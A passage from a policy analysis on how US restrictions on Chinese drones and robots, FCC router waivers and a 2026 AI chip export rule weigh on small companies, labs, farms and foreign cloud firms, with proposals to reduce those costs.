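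The small providers got their waiver too. Telecompaper's *FCC issues Covered List waiver for ISP-modified internet routers* reports that the FCC granted it to members of both associations for one year, the same period as AT&T's. This is good evidence that smaller companies can also obtain relief. But the small providers applied six weeks after AT&T got its waiver, and they relied heavily on the orders that larger companies had already won. Their associations also had lawyers in Washington. A robotics laboratory or a farm with two drones has nobody comparable to file for it, and a provider that belongs to neither association isn't covered.

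Large firms seem to get relief sooner and on broader terms, but smaller ones can get it if they organise. The FCC could remove most of the difference by extending the first waiver of each kind to every company in the same position. It made AT&T, the cable companies, Verizon and the rural providers each ask for permission to swap memory chips, even though the national security question was the same for all of them.

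### What happened with drones

Restrictions on the Chinese drone maker DJI began long before those on robots. The US Army stopped using its drones in 2017, and the Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List in 2020. In December 2023 Congress barred federal agencies from buying Chinese drones, and two years later the FCC added all new foreign-produced drones to its Covered List.

Public agencies faced these costs early. The Interior Department, which uses drones to fight fires and survey land, grounded most of its fleet of about 800 in 2020. According to an internal memo reported by the Financial Times in 2021, Pentagon-approved replacements cost 8 to 14 times as much as the department's existing drones and met only around a fifth of its needs. Very few models were approved at the time, and the choice has improved since.

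Florida made its police and fire departments give up DJI drones in 2023. A state senator valued the grounded drones at about $200 million, but the legislature provided only $25 million to replace them. An Orlando police sergeant told senators that his department's DJI drones had not failed once in five years, while drones from the state's approved makers had failed five times in 18 months. One department's experience doesn't prove much about reliability in general.

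In a survey by the Drone Service Providers Alliance, a trade group, about two thirds of respondents said they would go out of business without Chinese drones. The Pilot Institute, a training company, surveyed more than 8,000 people in 2025, and about 43% expected a ban to have an extremely negative or business-ending effect. Both surveys recorded fears, mostly from people who opposed a ban, and actual closures will probably be far fewer because owners can keep the drones they have. Farms are in a similar position because DJI, a Chinese company, makes most of the crop-spraying drones used in the United States. Conditional approvals have helped farms a little. By September 2026, the approved drones included spraying models from the Hungarian company ABZ Innovation and the American company Ceres Air.

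American drone companies grew, but not in the consumer market. Skydio, the best known, sold a camera drone to the public for about $1,000 until 2023, when it left that market to concentrate on military, police and industrial buyers, who pay far more per drone. Stieler calls the experience with DJI "cautionary" because the United States still has no competitive mass-market producer of consumer drones. The September list of approvals supports this, since nearly all the drones on it are for inspection, farming, deliveries or public safety, and the closest thing to a consumer product is a drone for classrooms.

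Skydio also shows that an American maker can still depend on China. When China sanctioned it in October 2024, it lost its battery supplier and had to ration customers to one battery per drone for several months. Robot makers would be just as exposed. Stieler points to their motors, gearboxes, batteries and sensors, and above all to the rare earth magnets in the motors, since China does more than 90% of the refining and manufacturing for them.

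The drone record is an imperfect guide to the robot ban, though, because ordinary Americans could buy almost any DJI drone until December 2025, so a domestic consumer maker never had a protected market. The robot ban protects domestic makers while the industry is still young. The government has also made the drone exemptions more useful to investors. Conditional approvals for drones were due to end on 31 December 2026, but the FCC (2026) later extended them for as long as the maker keeps to its plan for American production and passes updated vetting. A company can borrow more easily against such an approval than against one that expires within the year.

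The robot ban will probably matter less to police than the drone ban did, because most of the police robot dogs in the news have been Spot, which has always been expensive. In 2023, Los Angeles accepted a donation of about $278,000 to buy one with its equipment and support.

### Cloud companies in five countries

The November 2026 chip rule puts small buyers abroad at a disadvantage. Local companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence for advanced AI chips, while competitors with a US headquarters or parent do not.

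Suppose two companies in Jakarta each order 1,000 chips to rent out to Indonesian banks and hospitals. One is Indonesian and the other is a subsidiary of an American cloud company:

| | Indonesian company | American subsidiary |
|---|---|---|
| Before delivery | The supplier applies for a licence | The supplier reports the sale |
| Likely wait | About two months, if BIS takes its 2025 average of 62 days | None for this licence |
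| Risk of refusal | Yes | No, on this ground |
| Large Chinese customers | Separate licence above 12,000,000 TPP | The same |

If each chip earns $3 an hour and customers use it 70% of the time, a wait of 62 days costs the Indonesian company about $3.1 million in rent:

1,000 × 62 × 24 × 0.7 × $3 ≈ $3.1 million

The price and usage are invented, and some of the rent would be delayed, not lost. But a hospital that needs computing in January will sign with the company that can promise it, and chips lose value during the delay. The Indonesian company also has to persuade a bank to lend against chips that may never arrive. Suppliers had already stopped some deliveries to the region within weeks of the rule, so the company could wait much longer than average. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule gives orders already on their way only a conditional 30-day grace period.

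The Indonesian company could avoid the problem by renting chips from its American competitor and reselling the computing time at a small margin, or by selling itself to an American owner. Governments that want computing under local control are unlikely to welcome either option. Some buyers may turn to Huawei if it has chips to spare.

BIS has a serious reason to treat these countries differently. Megaspeed was based in Singapore, and prosecutors in other cases have described chips passing through Malaysia. A large American cloud company also has much to lose from helping a smuggler, and it is fully within reach of American courts. But where a company has its headquarters is an imperfect test of whether it can be trusted. Hao Global, which admitted smuggling, was a Texas company, and Earthmade Computer, whose owner is accused of it, is in California. A well-run cloud company in São Paulo,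 meanwhile, has to wait for a licence because of what companies in other countries did.

### Ways to lower the cost

Supporters say these rules improve security and strengthen American industry. Small buyers can get most of the security benefit more cheaply. A laboratory can take its Chinese robots offline, which would deal with most of the danger from hidden access like Unitree's cloud tunnel. The FCC could make this a condition of a larger research allowance.

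The industrial benefit is harder to get at no cost, but researchers should not be the ones to pay. If the US government wants an American equivalent of Unitree, it could promise to buy the first 2,000 open research humanoids that an American company can deliver at $50,000 each, and give them to universities. That would cost $100 million, which is less than making up the difference for 100 laboratories like the one above. A start-up could show such an order to investors, whereas the ban offers it only the possibility of customers.

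Start-ups also need parts, and the Foundation for American Innovation admits that many American robot makers will struggle to reach 65% domestic content in the short run. It wants the Department of War to publish clear criteria for approving companies that assemble in the United States, buy components from secure suppliers in allied countries and have a credible plan to switch to American ones. This is a good idea that would help small companies most, because they are least able to bear the risk of guessing what officials want. A shorter form for makers with low sales and a list of trusted foreign models, like the one for drones, would also help.

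For chips, BIS could exempt small orders. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule had an exception for buyers that bought up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. Smugglers could abuse such an exception by splitting purchases among many front companies, so BIS would need to know who owned each buyer. A lower limit might also be wise. In 2024 BIS created a way to approve foreign data centres in advance, after checking their security and customers. If it offered a simpler version to local companies in the five countries, with random checks on their chips, the Indonesian company could go through one inspection and then order on nearly the same terms as its American rival.
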